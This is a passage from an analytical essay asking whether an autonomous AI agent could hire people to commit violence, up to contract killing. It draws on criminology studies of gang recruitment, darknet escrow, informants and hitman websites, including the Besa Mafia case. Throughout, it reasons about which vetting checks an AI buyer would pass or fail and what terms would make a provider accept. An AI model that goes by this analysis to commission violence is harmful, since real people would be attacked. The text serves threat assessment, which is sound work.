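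A reputation for violence is one such sign. According to *What Stringer Bell Can Teach Us about Gangs* (Hoekstra, 2012), a short summary of Densley's research, gangs wanted recruits known for effective but disciplined violence. They treated members known for indiscriminate violence as a liability and sometimes turned on them. It is hard for a newcomer to invent a reputation like this because it depends on what other people remember seeing. An AI agent has no such past, and nobody in the neighbourhood could vouch for it.

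Interviews may make recruitment sound stricter than it is, since gang members have an interest in making their gangs seem hard to join. *Selection into Street Gangs* (Pyrooz and Densley, 2016) therefore used a long-running national survey of Americans to build a scale of such signals and test the theory.

Gangs probably screen recruits more strictly than most providers screen clients, because a provider can stop dealing with a bad client after one job, while a gang has to keep dealing with a bad recruit. But providers have the same reason to screen, since a client who knows who set the fire can do as much damage as a gang member who knows.

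The standard tests can also fail. Reason's *Reading People's Faces*, a review of Gambetta's book, retells a story about a prisoner called Prince, who convinced a group of inmates that he was tough by his readiness to use a razor. It turned out that he brought out the razor only when he knew he was about to enter a tough room. Prison life is a demanding test of character, yet the inmates were fooled even though they could observe him in person.

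### Shared guilt as security

Some criminals go beyond judging a partner's character and make sure he would suffer if he betrayed them. *How Violence Is a Source of Trust* (Washington Monthly, 2013) recounts the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that the right to be sued is one of the most valuable rights in business. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to get credit. Criminals can't sue each other, but two who know of each other's crimes can each threaten to report the other.

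Campana and Federico Varese tested this idea on evidence from two Italian court cases, in which police had tapped the phones of a Camorra group from near Naples and a Russian mafia group that had moved to Rome. They coded about 1,400 contacts among 51 people in the first group and 295 among 22 in the second. Members who shared information about violent acts cooperated more, even on jobs for which violence was useless or harmful, such as laundering money. Campana reports in the RCMP article that shared knowledge of violence created a stronger bond than family ties did. However, people who already work closely together also tend to learn each other's secrets, so phone taps can't fully show whether the shared knowledge or the cooperation came first.

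An experiment can separate the two. In Gambetta and Przepiorka's *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy* (2019), 186 students in Bologna played a game modelled on a robbery. Two players each chose to trust the other or stay out. If either stayed out, both got €4.50. If both trusted, a coin toss decided who held the loot. The holder could share it, which gave each player €6.50, or run off with €8.50, which cost the other player €1. A selfish player who expects everyone to be selfish should stay out, because an even chance of gaining €8.50 or losing €1 is worth €3.75 on average, less than the €4.50 for staying out.

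The students played eight rounds with changing partners. The researchers then labelled the 94 who had chosen to run off at least three times "hawks" and the other 92 "doves". In later rounds, some players could see or reveal these labels. In one version, a player could also pay 50 cents to impose a €4 fine on a partner known to be a hawk. The fine represented a report to the police.

Without the fine, hawks who recognised each other mostly cheated. With it, pairs of hawks who had both chosen to reveal what they were cooperated about as often as pairs of doves, because being open to punishment made them trustworthy. But most hawks would not take the risk, and they revealed themselves less often when a fine was possible. The few who did may also have been unusually shrewd, so the result is better evidence that the mechanism can work than of how often criminals use it. The experiment did not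 cover the most extreme form of the mechanism, in which someone commits a crime in order to have something to confess.

Outside the laboratory, the bond can be mutual or one-sided. Gambetta and Przepiorka cite research on Chinese businessmen who visit prostitutes together, which gives each of them compromising information about the others. In the one-sided form, a criminal group asks a newcomer to confess to a crime or commit one, which tests his nerve and gives the group evidence against him. Either form works only if the authorities are likely to punish the offence if someone reports it and unlikely to discover it themselves.

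Gambetta and Przepiorka say that the method is useless among people who are immune to enforcement. An AI agent acting alone is also immune because it cannot be imprisoned, so it could admit to any number of crimes without giving the provider leverage over it.

When a provider agrees to a job, his message is evidence of a crime, which the agent can keep and use against him. According to Gambetta and Przepiorka, one-sided disclosure is so risky that the person who reveals himself will want a high payoff in return. A provider who knew that his client was software should therefore charge more than he would charge a human, or refuse the job. A provider who believes his client is a person might wrongly assume that the client has as much to lose as he does.

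A human who works through an agent could offer this kind of security because he can go to prison. But he would have to prove who he is, which defeats the purpose of hiding behind the agent.

### Online markets mostly check the seller

Cybercriminals cooperate widely, even though they often trade without learning each other's names. Lusthaus (2012), in *Trust in the world of cybercrime*, argues that this anonymity makes it hard both to judge a partner and to retaliate if a deal goes wrong. Lusthaus (2018), in *Honour Among (Cyber)thieves?*, again describes collaboration among cybercriminals as prevalent. According to the University of Oxford, he spent seven years on his research and interviewed almost 250 people, including police, security professionals and former cybercriminals.

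Anonymous criminals trade with each other so readily that online markets may have dropped screening, in which case an AI buyer might fit in with everyone else. Some evidence supports this. In *Uncovering the Trust Signals Supporting Telegram's Cybercrime Economy*, Ricaldi, Marjanov and colleagues analysed 1.1 million messages from 167 cybercrime communities on Telegram and found that most were easy to enter. Anyone could find 143 of them by searching, and only 24 required an invitation or a special link. Four of the six older forums that Holt and colleagues studied were also open to any visitor.

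But the checks that these markets do have mainly concern the seller, because the buyer bears nearly all the risk of fraud. In the markets for stolen card data that Holt and colleagues describe, the buyer pays first and then waits, typically for a day or two, to see whether anything arrives.

Holt and colleagues examined 9,117 posts made on the six forums between 2007 and 2012 to see which features of a seller or an advertisement were associated with praise from customers.

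| Feature of the seller or advertisement | Positive comments compared with sellers without it |
|---|---|
| Regular member's rank on the forum | About 21 times as many |
| Russian-language advertisement | About 18 times as many |
| Offer of customer support | About 2.4 times as many |
| Payment by Western Union | About 93% fewer |
| Offer of escrow | No statistically significant difference |

The researchers warn that the two largest figures should be treated with caution. The comparison group for rank included banned and unverified users, so almost any member in good standing would look well liked by comparison. Only about 2% of the advertisements were in Russian. Comments also don't prove that a sale took place, since swindlers can praise themselves from fake accounts. The overall pattern still makes sense, because a rank that takes time to earn was associated with trust, while an offer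 of escrow, which anyone can type into an advertisement, was not. Holt and colleagues conclude that these markets are semi-sorted.

*Understanding markers of trust*, a study of stolen-data markets, found instead that buyers may be unable to tell credible sellers from the rest. It measured trust by the price a seller could ask. The other study used a different measure, which may explain some of the disagreement. Both studies examine how buyers judge sellers, as does *Go See a Specialist?* (van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues, 2020), which found that the seller's profile predicted sales of cybercrime products better than the products' features did.

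Ricaldi and colleagues identified eleven kinds of trust signal, including vouching, warranties and free samples. In a sample of 300 messages, those selling something contained 0.70 signals on average, compared with 0.09 for those giving something away. The theory predicts this difference, since people need little reassurance about a free tutorial. But signals were sparse overall. In a simulation of how people browse these communities, about 70% of users saw five or fewer among roughly 120 messages.

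The markets' own policing also mostly targets dishonest sellers. Chua and Collier, in *Fighting the "blackheart airports"*, followed groups that police the illegal Chinese market for tools to get around internet censorship. One group ruled on complaints about fraudulent services and knocked six guilty ones offline during the study. It mainly protected customers, but it also exposed the personal details of people who tried to cheat honest sellers.

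Online sellers may still check their buyers in ways that these studies missed. The studies by Holt and colleagues and by Ricaldi and colleagues set out to examine the signals that sellers send, and the second explicitly left out what criminals do to avoid the police. Many sales also move to private conversations that researchers can't see. Some forums are much stricter. Holt and colleagues mention ones where existing members vet each newcomer, who must also pay to enter.

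These markets are also a poor guide to hiring violence for a more basic reason, which is that they mostly sell things that can be sent, such as stolen data or drugs. Someone selling stolen card numbers is paid before delivering them and can work from anywhere. If the buyer is a police officer, the officer gets only the card numbers and perhaps a false name. Someone hired to beat a person up has to go near the victim, and the client knows who the victim is. If the client is an officer, other police can be waiting there. Easy access to a market for stolen data is therefore poor evidence that violence is easy to hire. Advertisements by supposed hitmen do not provide better evidence, because someone who only intends to keep the deposit has no reason to screen clients.

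### Which checks would stop an AI buyer

The table applies the theory to an AI agent with no human to stand in for it. The last column is inference, because none of this research tested the checks on an AI agent.

| Check | What it measures | Why it works on humans | Effect on an AI buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal acquaintance | Past behaviour, and where to find the client | Years of shared life are hard to invent | Blocked |
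| Vouching | Whether a known person will answer for the client | The guarantor suffers if he is wrong | Blocked unless a person agrees to vouch |
| Meeting in person | Appearance, speech and nerve | Impostors give themselves away, and the client also takes a risk | Blocked |
| Shared background or prison history | Long membership of the same world | It takes years, and others can confirm it | Blocked if the provider asks around |
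| A demand that the client commit a crime first | That the client is not police and has something to lose | Officers face limits on what they may do, and the crime becomes evidence against the client | Blocked as a bond, because software cannot go to prison |
| Account age and transaction history | Whether the client has kept earlier bargains | A record takes time to build, and cheating destroys it | Unaffected, or helped because waiting costs it little |
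| Deposit | Ability to pay, and seriousness | Time-wasters will not part with money | Unaffected if it has funds |

An AI agent would fail checks that require a client to have a body, a past among people, or the possibility of being punished. Checks based on money or computer records would either not affect the agent or help it. But these checks are poor at detecting whether a client is working with the police, which is what a seller most needs to know. A deposit shows that a client can pay, but police forces have budgets, so it doesn't rule out an officer. An account with a long history may belong to an informant or to someone the police recently arrested.

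A provider can demand that a client commit a crime both as a bond and as a test for police. If the client is an AI agent, the crime is worthless as a bond, for the reason Gambetta and Przepiorka give. The demand might still have some value as a test for police, because the limits on what officers may do apply whatever tools they use. But the provider would have to know that the crime was real and that this client had committed it, which is difficult to establish about someone he has never met.

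Kinship is the strictest form of personal acquaintance. Campana explains that criminals can learn who a relative is and where he lives more easily than they can for a stranger. This makes a relative easier to punish. Almost no human client is related to the seller, and an AI agent has no relatives or home.

Vouching is the check most likely to change the outcome, because one willing person could get a buyer accepted who would otherwise be rejected. A provider who trusts an intermediary may never ask about the client. But the intermediary then has to judge whether the client is working with the police, will pay and will keep quiet. He could honestly vouch for an agent only after some dealings with it had gone well, and someone would have had to take the first of those jobs without any guarantee.

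## How criminal deals are enforced and informants punished

A client who passes a provider's checks must still convince the provider that he will keep his promises, which are usually to pay the rest of the fee after the job and to keep quiet. No court will enforce these promises, so their credibility depends on what the client would lose by breaking them.

A promise becomes a credible commitment when the person making it has arranged to lose something by breaking it. In his RCMP article, Campana gives the ceremonial example of Buckingham Palace keeping a member of parliament hostage until the British monarch returns safely from a visit to Parliament. Criminals offer hostages such as money, their reputations, relatives, evidence of their own crimes or their own bodies. Of these, an AI agent can offer money and perhaps a reputation.

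### Repeat business and reputation

The simplest reason to keep a bargain is the hope of another one. Let *v* be what a trader earns from an honest deal, *g* the extra he would gain by cheating on the present one, and *p* the chance after each deal that the same two people will trade again. If cheating ends the relationship, honesty pays when

*p* × *v* / (1 − *p*) > *g*

A trader has less reason to steal from a partner when they are unlikely to trade again. In a hypothetical example, each deal earns the trader $1,000. If there is always a 90% chance of another deal, future trade is worth $9,000, which is more than the trader would gain by stealing $5,000. If the chance is 20%, future trade is worth only $250, so stealing earns more. Repeat business is more likely in drug dealing, where a customer may come back every week, than in arson, where someone who wants a particular house burned down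 only wants it done once.

*How to Disrupt a Market* (Gallo, Heath and colleagues, 2026) tested how much traders depend on past dealings. In the experiment, 392 people recruited online traded imaginary goods for 20 rounds, in groups of three sellers and four buyers. Sellers could advertise better goods than they had made, and buyers could rate them afterwards. In one version, a fifth of purchases never arrived, whatever the seller had done. In another, the researchers replaced a fifth of the ratings with random ones.

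The false ratings did not measurably reduce the gains from trade, whereas the missing deliveries cut those gains by 70% and sellers' earnings by 63%. Part of this was the value of the lost goods, but the fall was still significant after the researchers allowed for that, because buyers increasingly stopped buying. Buyers also tended to return to the seller who had served them in the previous round, which Gallo and colleagues think may explain why false ratings did so little harm. The participants had no police to fear, so the percentages won't carry over to real crime. But if people rely this much on their own experience, a first-time buyer is at a disadvantage.

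A public reputation can partly replace personal experience. *Online Illegal Cryptomarkets* (Haynie and Duxbury, 2024) reviews research on darknet markets, illegal trading websites that people reach through software that hides their location. Sellers with better ratings sell more and can charge more. Some keep their customers after a market closes by using the same name on the next one. But the ratings are unreliable. Some sellers buy from themselves to leave good reviews. Some buyers give five stars before the goods arrive to avoid angering the seller, and never correct the rating. Some studies suggest that ratings matter mainly for a buyer's first purchase from a seller.

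The threat of losing a good name deters cheating only if the name would be hard to replace. Waiting is little burden to an agent, so it could build good records on several accounts at once and lose little by ruining one. A provider should therefore find an agent's good record less reassuring than a person's, although he can't tell whether an account belongs to an agent or a person. The model behind an account can also change overnight. Models differed widely in how often they broke agreements in the vending-machine simulation, so a record that one model earned may be a poor guide to how its replacement will behave.

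### Who holds the money

When strangers who don't trust each other make a deal, the provider can disappear with money paid in advance, or the buyer can refuse to pay after the job is done. Escrow is meant to prevent both, so one might expect anonymous traders to prefer it.

Andrei, Barrera and colleagues (2023), in *Trust intermediary in a cryptomarket for illegal drugs*, found that buyers mostly did not prefer offers with escrow. They analysed 466,714 drug sales made between 2015 and early 2017 on AlphaBay, a large darknet market. To make the comparison fair, they looked at offers that the same seller had posted at about the same time, some with escrow and some requiring payment in advance. Offers with escrow sold about 5.4 fewer items each, a large difference given that the average offer sold about 15.

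They attribute this to escrow interfering with trust that traders have already built. Sellers with more returning customers used escrow slightly less, and its effect on sales was worse for sellers with many good reviews. Buyers who paid in advance also left warmer comments and used words about trust more often. Sellers chose which offers to put in escrow, so something else about those offers may explain part of the difference.

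Above about $1,100, however, offers with escrow sold more. A seller's reputation and his $300 deposit with the market are enough to protect a small order, but not one so large that he would gain by keeping the money and leaving the market. Someone who pays a stranger several thousand dollars for an attack faces the same risk and has no earlier dealings to rely on, so he has good reason to want escrow.

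Escrow works much better for parcels than for attacks, however, because a third party can't easily verify an attack. On AlphaBay, the market released the money when the buyer confirmed that the drugs had arrived, and settled the dispute if he didn't. After an attack, a buyer whom nobody can punish could falsely deny that the provider carried it out, and a provider who expects this will ask for more of the fee in advance.

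The third party may also steal the money. In an exit scam, the people who run a market close it without warning and take all the money held in escrow. *Dark Ending* (Wang, Arief and Hernandez-Castro) lists how 21 major English-language markets closed between 2019 and 2022.

| How the market ended | Number of markets |
|---|---|
| Exit scam | 10 |
| Voluntary closure | 6 |
| Police action | 5 |

Theft by the operators was the most common ending, though the researchers relied on public information and may have misclassified some closures. The operators of one market, Aurora, told an interviewer that greedy administrators would run off with three to five million within about five months. About three months later, they ran an exit scam themselves.

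Users often can't tell an exit scam from a police operation. In July 2025, Abacus Market, the highest-grossing market in the Western world, went offline after weeks of complaints that users could not withdraw their money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Abacus Market Shutters After Exit Scam, Say Experts* reports that the market's administrator blamed a cyberattack and a rush of new users, while outside experts thought an exit scam was likely but could not rule out a police operation. According to TRM Labs' *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam*, a forum administrator in close contact with the market's team did not believe the police were responsible. Users lose their money in either case, but if the police have the servers, they may also have the users' messages.

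A third party that holds the messages can also use them for blackmail. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that days after an apparent exit scam, the owners of another drug market, Incognito, demanded between $100 and $20,000 from each buyer and seller. They threatened to publish the chats and payment records of anyone who refused. A provider could not ignore such a threat, though an agent acting alone could, so by agreeing to escrow he gives a stranger evidence against himself.

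While a market is running, its administrators can ban cheats, and users can expose them on the forums. *Conflict Management in Illicit Drug Cryptomarkets* describes many such informal controls. Administrators can also warn all users at once. *Risk Avoidance Behavior on Darknet Marketplaces* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2024) used one such warning as a natural test of how sellers and customers respond to risk. *Conflict and Victimization in Online Drug Markets* (Bergeron, Décary-Hétu and Ouellet, 2021) surveyed 49 online drug sellers and found that they rarely experienced conflict, although anonymity did not protect them from all of it. The survey probably understates the problem, since sellers driven out of business by cheats were less likely to be there to answer. Two strangers who arrange an attack in a private chat have no administrator to complain to and no forum that both of them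 care about.

### Family and shared guilt

Offline groups can also bind their members through kinship and shared knowledge of violence. In Campana and Varese's phone-tap study, shared knowledge of violence was the stronger bond, but kinship mattered too. In the Camorra clan, two members were in contact more often if both were close relatives of the boss. However, Campana and Varese conclude that family has no special power in organised crime, and that criminals will use something more reliable than kinship when they have it.

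The clan's boss had a more reliable method, which was to make every member of a murder squad fire at least one shot, according to a passage from the study in Washington Monthly. Each man could then have the others convicted, so none of them could safely confess.

The statistical evidence is less direct than this story, because Campana and Varese measured cooperation by how often people were in contact. Partners may talk often because they trust each other or because they feel they have to keep checking on each other. The boss's rule is clearer evidence that he at least thought shared guilt would keep his men quiet.

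Neither an AI agent nor a human client who only sends messages can personally use violence to enforce a deal, so the difficulty of enforcement comes mostly from anonymity and distance. But a human client commits a crime when he pays for an attack, and if the police identify him, the provider's testimony could help convict him. This gives him some reason to treat the provider fairly, which an agent acting alone doesn't have.

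### The threat of violence

Jacobs and Wright interviewed 52 active street criminals in St. Louis for *Street Justice*. They argue that offenders take revenge partly because they have nowhere else to turn. A drug dealer who reports a robbery draws attention to his own business. Jacobs and Wright argue that few offenders would go to the police even with a guarantee of immunity, because the state can't enforce an illegal contract and a code of honour forbids cooperation with the authorities.

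Greene notes, however, that violence uses up resources, attracts the police and can damage a group's reputation, so successful criminals avoid it when they can. Research she cites found that suburban drug sellers more often put up with a loss or avoided the person who had cheated them, while violent retaliation was common in poor inner-city areas. A provider's ability to hurt a client therefore matters mainly as a threat, and the client will believe it only if the provider knows the client's identity and where to find him.

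Online traders are safe from physical attack, as Haynie and Duxbury point out, but for the same reason they can't use violence to make anyone cooperate. Even a provider of violence can't hurt an anonymous client. If the client is an AI agent, it has no body to attack, even if he traces the messages. An agent would also have trouble punishing a provider who cheats. To have him beaten up, it would have to hire a second stranger, who could cheat it just as easily.

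### Punishing informants

The provider also needs the client to keep quiet. *Snitching and the Code of the Street* (Rosenfeld, Jacobs and Wright, 2003) reports interviews with 20 street offenders about "snitching", which means giving the police incriminating information in return for money or a lighter punishment. Most of the offenders said they rarely or never went to the police for help. The paper found that most informants talk only when they think they have no other choice, and that snitching often leads to retaliation, which can start a cycle of revenge.

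The study does not give a rate of retaliation against informants, and twenty interviews couldn't establish one, so "often" is about as precise as this evidence allows. A reliable rate would be hard to get from any source, because police keep informants' names secret and offenders don't retaliate against informants they never discover. Interviews with offenders are therefore likely to overrepresent the informants who were found out. Some of the people offenders attack may also not have informed at all.

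The danger to an informant is roughly the chance that offenders identify him multiplied by the chance that they then attack him. To use invented figures again, if offenders identified one informant in ten and attacked half of those they identified, an informant would face a 5% chance of attack. Someone who has heard of a few bad cases may believe his chance is much higher, and this belief keeps him quiet.

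A hired criminal's threat to punish a client is nearly useless if the client is anonymous, because the criminal has almost no chance of identifying them. An AI agent won't confess in return for a lighter sentence, but the police may not need its cooperation, because they can seize its records or require the company that runs the model to hand them over. The hired criminal can't control whether those records exist or how complete they are.

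If a person is behind the agent, that person can also inform on the provider. The provider may not know this person exists, so he can't frighten them into silence or judge how they would behave under questioning. A human client who writes his own messages is easier to assess, because the provider has been dealing with the person who knows about the crime.

### When a provider would accept

The calculation in the section on screening assumed that the provider would receive the whole fee and that the job cost him nothing. A fuller version includes the risk that the client doesn't pay.

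- *F* is the fee, and *a* is the share of it that the client pays in advance.
- *r* is the chance that the client never pays the rest.
- *C* is what the job costs the provider in time and expenses.
- *s* is the chance that the client is a police officer or an informant.
- *L* is the provider's loss if the police arrest him, in money terms.

The provider should accept when

(1 − *s*) × [*aF* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)*F* − *C*] > *s* × *L*

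The square brackets contain the profit he can expect from a genuine client, which is the advance, plus the rest of the fee discounted for the chance that the client never pays it, minus his costs. The right side is his expected loss from the chance that the client is working with the police.

In an illustrative case, a provider charges $10,000 with half in advance, faces a 40% chance that the client never pays the rest, and has costs of $2,000. The advance is worth $5,000 and the promised half $3,000, so the expected profit from a genuine client is $6,000 after costs. A provider who would pay $600,000 to avoid arrest should refuse once *s*, the chance that the client is not genuine, passes 6,000 / 606,000, or about 1%. A reckless recruit who puts *L*, the loss from arrest, at only $20,000 could accept a chance of up to 6,000 / 26,000, or about 23%.

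The table shows how far the buyer could change these limits by changing the terms.

| Terms | Highest *s* if *L* is $600,000 | Highest *s* if *L* is $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Half in advance, 40% chance that the rest never comes | 1.0% | 23% |
| Half in advance, and the provider expects no more | 0.5% | 13% |
| Nothing in advance, 40% chance of no payment | 0.7% | 17% |
| Whole fee in advance | 1.3% | 29% |
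| Fee doubled to $20,000, half in advance | 2.3% | 41% |

Better terms do little to persuade the cautious provider, because his main worry is prison and an anonymous buyer can do little to reduce that risk. Even if the buyer pays everything in advance, the provider will accept at most a 1.3% chance that the buyer is working with the police, up from 1.0%. To accept a 20% chance, he would need a fee of about $190,000.

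The two providers may face the same sentence, since *L* is only the loss each believes he would suffer if arrested. The formula also leaves out the chance that the police solve the crime without the client's help. Including that chance would lower all the limits in the table, and a reckless recruit would probably underestimate it too.

A provider who accepts must then decide whether to do the job. In the main example, he already has the $5,000 deposit. Going ahead would bring in another $3,000 on average and cost him $2,000, so he would gain $1,000. If he risks arrest only by going ahead, the cautious provider should do so only if *s* is below about 0.2%, and the reckless one only if it is below about 5%. This calculation understates the risk of taking the deposit and stopping there, because agreeing to the job may itself be a crime. But it shows that someone may accept an offer that isn't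 good enough to make him do the job.

Paying the whole fee in advance makes this worse. More providers will agree, but none has a financial reason to do the job, which would only cost them another $2,000. An angry human client who lives nearby might retaliate against a provider who keeps the money, but an anonymous client can do almost nothing. Fake hitman sites can profit from deposits without hurting anyone for the same reason. The people most likely to accept an AI buyer's offer are therefore those who badly underestimate the risk of prison and those who never intend to do the job.

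## Contract killing offline and on the dark web

Contract killers risk longer prison sentences than almost any other providers, so they should be the least willing to deal with anonymous buyers. Research on contract killing provides real cases to compare with this prediction, although the clients were human.

### Four studies

*Contract Killings in Australia* (Mouzos and Venditto, 2003) includes the largest set of cases. It counts 69 people killed under contract between July 1989 and June 2002, and 94 targets of failed plots. Asking someone to commit the murder was enough to count as a plot, so a plot could fail long before anyone came near the target.

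Two studies are British. *Killing for Money and the Economic Theory of Crime* (Cameron, 2014) looked at private individuals who want someone killed, excluding professional gangsters. According to *Killing for Money* (2013), a summary of the article, Cameron used a small sample of offences from 1972 to 2011 and consulted newspapers and the BBC. *The British Hitman* (MacIntyre, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) covered 1974 to 2013. The periods are nearly the same and both studies found payments as low as £200, so they probably share cases and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

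The fourth study, by James Black and N. M. Cravens, covers 30 murder-for-hire events in Tennessee involving 60 people. As Mouzos and Venditto summarise it, Black and Cravens treat a contract killing as a script, or sequence of steps, that both sides must follow. The client first decides that only a death will solve his problem and that someone else must cause it. He then presents the problem to another person in a way meant to draw them in, for example by offering money, property or sex. They settle the pay and the method only after both have accepted the plan.

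| Cases | Payment | How the plots ended |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1989 to 2002: 66 incidents with a death, 77 without | A$500 to A$100,000 offered in failed plots; A$2,000 to A$50,000 in nine completed killings | Half of the completed killings unsolved; an arrest in every failed plot |
| Britain, 1972 to 2011: a small sample | £200 to £1.5 million offered | In 86.7% of cases the killer left the body where it fell |
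| Britain, 1974 to 2013: 27 killings by 36 people | About £15,000 on average | Killings whose perpetrators are known |
| Tennessee: 30 events | Money, property or sex | Most events without an undercover officer ended in murder or attempted murder |

### How clients find killers

Mouzos and Venditto review earlier American research that describes three ways clients find killers. Some let it be known that they are looking, and a friend or acquaintance passes on the message. Others approach a man with a reputation as a contract killer. Still others ask someone with a violent record who may never have killed for money. All three methods depend on knowing people, or at least on knowing whom to ask about. Black and Cravens add a fourth, in which the client turns to a stranger, and they group it with cases in which the client turns to an undercover police officer.

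Mouzos and Venditto's case histories show how close the ties can be. In one, a man whose girlfriend had left him asked an old associate, who had served in the British army, to kill her new partner. To justify the murder, he falsely claimed that the target had harmed a woman and her children. The associate went to the police. In another case, a married man and his lover wanted his wife dead, and they used a killer who was also having an affair with the lover. The lover promised the killer $50,000 for this murder and a second one.

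An AI agent could easily make up a story like the first man's, but would have much more trouble finding an old associate to tell it to.

The same American research offers one precedent for hiring at a distance. Clients who approached known killers usually did so by telephone, without earlier personal contact, and most did not meet the killer until after the murder. Clients therefore do not always need to meet the killer beforehand, which helps an AI buyer. But these accounts are more than forty years old, and the client still had to know which number to call. They also concern men whose living depended on their reputation as killers, which was true of few killers in the later studies.

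### What low prices show

Roddy and Holt (2020), in *An Assessment of Hitmen and Contracted Violence Providers Operating Online*, cite Cameron for an average Australian price of A$16,000 and Mouzos and Venditto for an average British price of £10,000. They seem to have swapped the citations, since Cameron's cases are British and Mouzos and Venditto's are Australian. The average in the Australian study is A$16,500. It is based on offers in failed plots, so it reflects what clients were willing to promise, not what killers received.

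Even so, the fees are strikingly small. By the simple calculation in the section on screening, someone who would pay $1 million to avoid a life sentence should refuse to kill for $10,000 if there is more than about a 1% chance that the client is an undercover officer. People who accept such fees must either be nearly certain that the client is genuine or give little thought to prison.

Cameron suggests that some of these payments are closer to a gift than a wage. A friend who feels sorry for the client may kill for a token sum that he would not accept from a stranger. Roddy and Holt add that killers may accept less from people they trust, and that inexperienced killers may have to charge less. To the extent that trust and sympathy explain the low prices, those prices are a poor guide to what an anonymous buyer would pay.

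### Inexperienced killers and failed plots

According to Roddy and Holt, almost none of the killers in the British sample from 1974 to 2013 had carried out a contract killing before. Birmingham City University's *Shadowy World of Britain's Discount Hitmen Revealed in New Study* (2014) lists the researchers' four types of killer: the novice, the dilettante, the journeyman and the master. The University of Brighton mentions one experienced killer, John Childs, who committed six murders in the 1970s, including that of a ten-year-old boy who had seen his father shot.

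Inexperienced killers make mistakes. Some of the Australian killers forgot their weapons, brought faulty guns, or went to the wrong address and chose the wrong victim. One drowned while struggling with his target, who survived. The man convicted of ordering the murder of a New South Wales member of parliament in 1994 had first tried to hire other killers, but they were either incompetent or could not bring themselves to do it.

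Beginners also have no established way of checking clients, so an AI buyer might avoid detection more easily with them than with a professional. But because they are inexperienced, they are also more likely to fail at the fourth condition, doing the job.

In 75 of 77 failed plots in Australia, police learned of the plot from a witness or informant, and in 38 of these they then used a covert operation. How police learned of the other two is not recorded. Anyone a client approaches could report the plot, including people who refuse the job. An AI agent can approach far more people than a human client can, but each approach carries the same risk.

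Clients with criminal connections succeeded much more often than private individuals. Of 31 people targeted over the end of a relationship, 28 survived, and police solved all the cases. All 15 people targeted in organised crime cases died, and 12 of those killings were still unsolved when the researchers collected their data. Mouzos and Venditto used the victim's age and sex and the client's motive to estimate the chance that a plot in their sample had failed. It was 95% for a woman targeted in a domestic dispute and 12% for a man targeted over drugs or organised crime.

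They think that criminals are better at finding competent killers, and that people who know about such plots are too involved or too frightened to go to the police. An AI agent is more like the husband than the gang leader, because it has money at best, no contacts, and no reputation that would frighten anyone into silence.

Because a contract killer is usually a stranger to the victim, detectives look for whoever had a reason to want the victim dead. In about a third of the solved Australian killings, the victim and the client had been partners or had a similarly close tie. An AI agent acting alone has an advantage over a husband who hires a killer, because it has no marriage, inheritance or business partnership to lead detectives to it. A person who uses an agent to hire a killer still has a motive, so the police will want to interview him.

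### Murders and plots that nobody records

In the Australian figures, 66 of 143 incidents, or 46%, ended in a death. This is not the success rate of people who try to hire a killer, because the study used different criteria for completed and failed plots. It included a killing if there was enough evidence to suggest a contract, even if nobody was ever charged, but included a failed plot only if someone reported it, police made an arrest and the case was already public.

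The sample therefore misses clients who gave up after a friend refused, and those who paid a swindler and could hardly report it. If police had learned of only one in five failed plots, there would have been 385 failed plots, and the success rate would have been about 15%. The sample also misses murders that passed for accidents or in which nobody suspected a hired killer. If there were as many of these as known contract killings, and police had learned of every failed plot, the rate would have been 63%.

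The same problem affects the comparison between gangs and private individuals. The organised-crime category contains no failed plots, but Mouzos and Venditto mention that police sometimes hear of such a plot and prevent it without arresting anyone, and these cases are not in their data. Many of the killings they attribute to organised crime are also unsolved, so they are inferring that a contract existed.

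Clients who hired a killer anonymously and succeeded are the most likely to be missing from the studies, so the studies are better evidence of how these attempts fail than of how often they succeed.

### Advertisements for killers

An agent without acquaintances would probably look online, where people openly advertise murder. Roddy and Holt studied 24 such advertisements between August 2018 and September 2019, 20 on the dark web and four on the ordinary web. Each was a separate website that openly offered violence, so the study provides little evidence about people who advertise in coded language elsewhere.

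The sites tried to look credible in several ways. Eleven mentioned a military background, seven claimed links to the mafia or other criminals, and fourteen said they ran a network of killers. Five promised proof of the murder. One linked to news reports of unsolved killings, which Roddy and Holt consider a poor attempt to look legitimate. Ten listed jobs or targets they would refuse.

Very few of these claims would be hard for a swindler to fake. Anyone can claim to be a former soldier or promise not to kill children. Nine sites offered escrow, but a swindler can own the escrow service too. Eighteen of the 24 wanted at least some of the money in advance, which both real killers and swindlers have reason to ask for.

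The lack of checks on customers is more revealing, because a real contract killer would need to know much more about a client than whether he could pay a $250 consultation fee. Eight sites specified what a customer should tell them, and the one Roddy and Holt quote at length asked mostly about the victim. Another assured customers that it was not a police trap, on the grounds that it never asked for their names. The closest thing to a check that the study reports is a consultation fee, which two sites charged and one said was meant to put off time-wasters, though two sites did ask people applying for jobs as killers to send videos of themselves shooting.

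Roddy and Holt found that online prices were higher than the offline estimates, and suggest that customers may pay extra for anonymity and apparent legitimacy. The evidence that online prices are higher is thin. The seven sites that gave a price for a cheap killing averaged $23,302, compared with offline averages of about $11,200 in Australia and $18,000 in Britain. But a few expensive sites raised the online average, and the median was $12,500, between the two offline averages. Only three sites priced a professional killing, two at $20,000 and one at $120,000.

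These are also asking prices, which nobody may ever have paid. Roddy and Holt say that the sellers' efforts to look legitimate run contrary to media reports that all such advertisements are fake, but a fraudster would also try to look legitimate. They acknowledge that customers cannot verify the sellers' claims, and that unusually high prices in markets for stolen data can indicate a dishonest seller. What happened to a site's customers is better evidence of whether it is genuine than its advertisements are.

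### Besa Mafia

The best-documented case is Besa Mafia, a dark-web site that claimed to connect customers with killers from organised crime. It had customer accounts, a messaging system and an offer of escrow, like a real drug market. In 2016 Chris Monteiro, a British cybersecurity professional who exposed dark-web scams in his spare time, recognised the site as a fake from its stock photographs, poor spelling and implausible story. He described his investigation to Jack Rhysider on the podcast *Darknet Diaries*.

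The site's administrator, known as Yura, worked hard to protect its reputation. He paid people to praise it online and tried to change Monteiro's mind, then to bribe him. When that failed, Monteiro received a video of someone burning a piece of paper with his blog's address on it and then setting fire to a car.

Monteiro opened an account under the name Boaty McBoatface and ordered the murder of Bob the Builder, a character from children's television. The site accepted the order. A basic security flaw then let him read other customers' messages, and he saved more than a hundred. Some were jokes or spam, but in others, customers gave the names and addresses of real people, discussed alibis and negotiated payment. One man had paid $20,000 for the murder of a 14-year-old boy in New Jersey. He had groomed the boy online, and the boy had told his parents.

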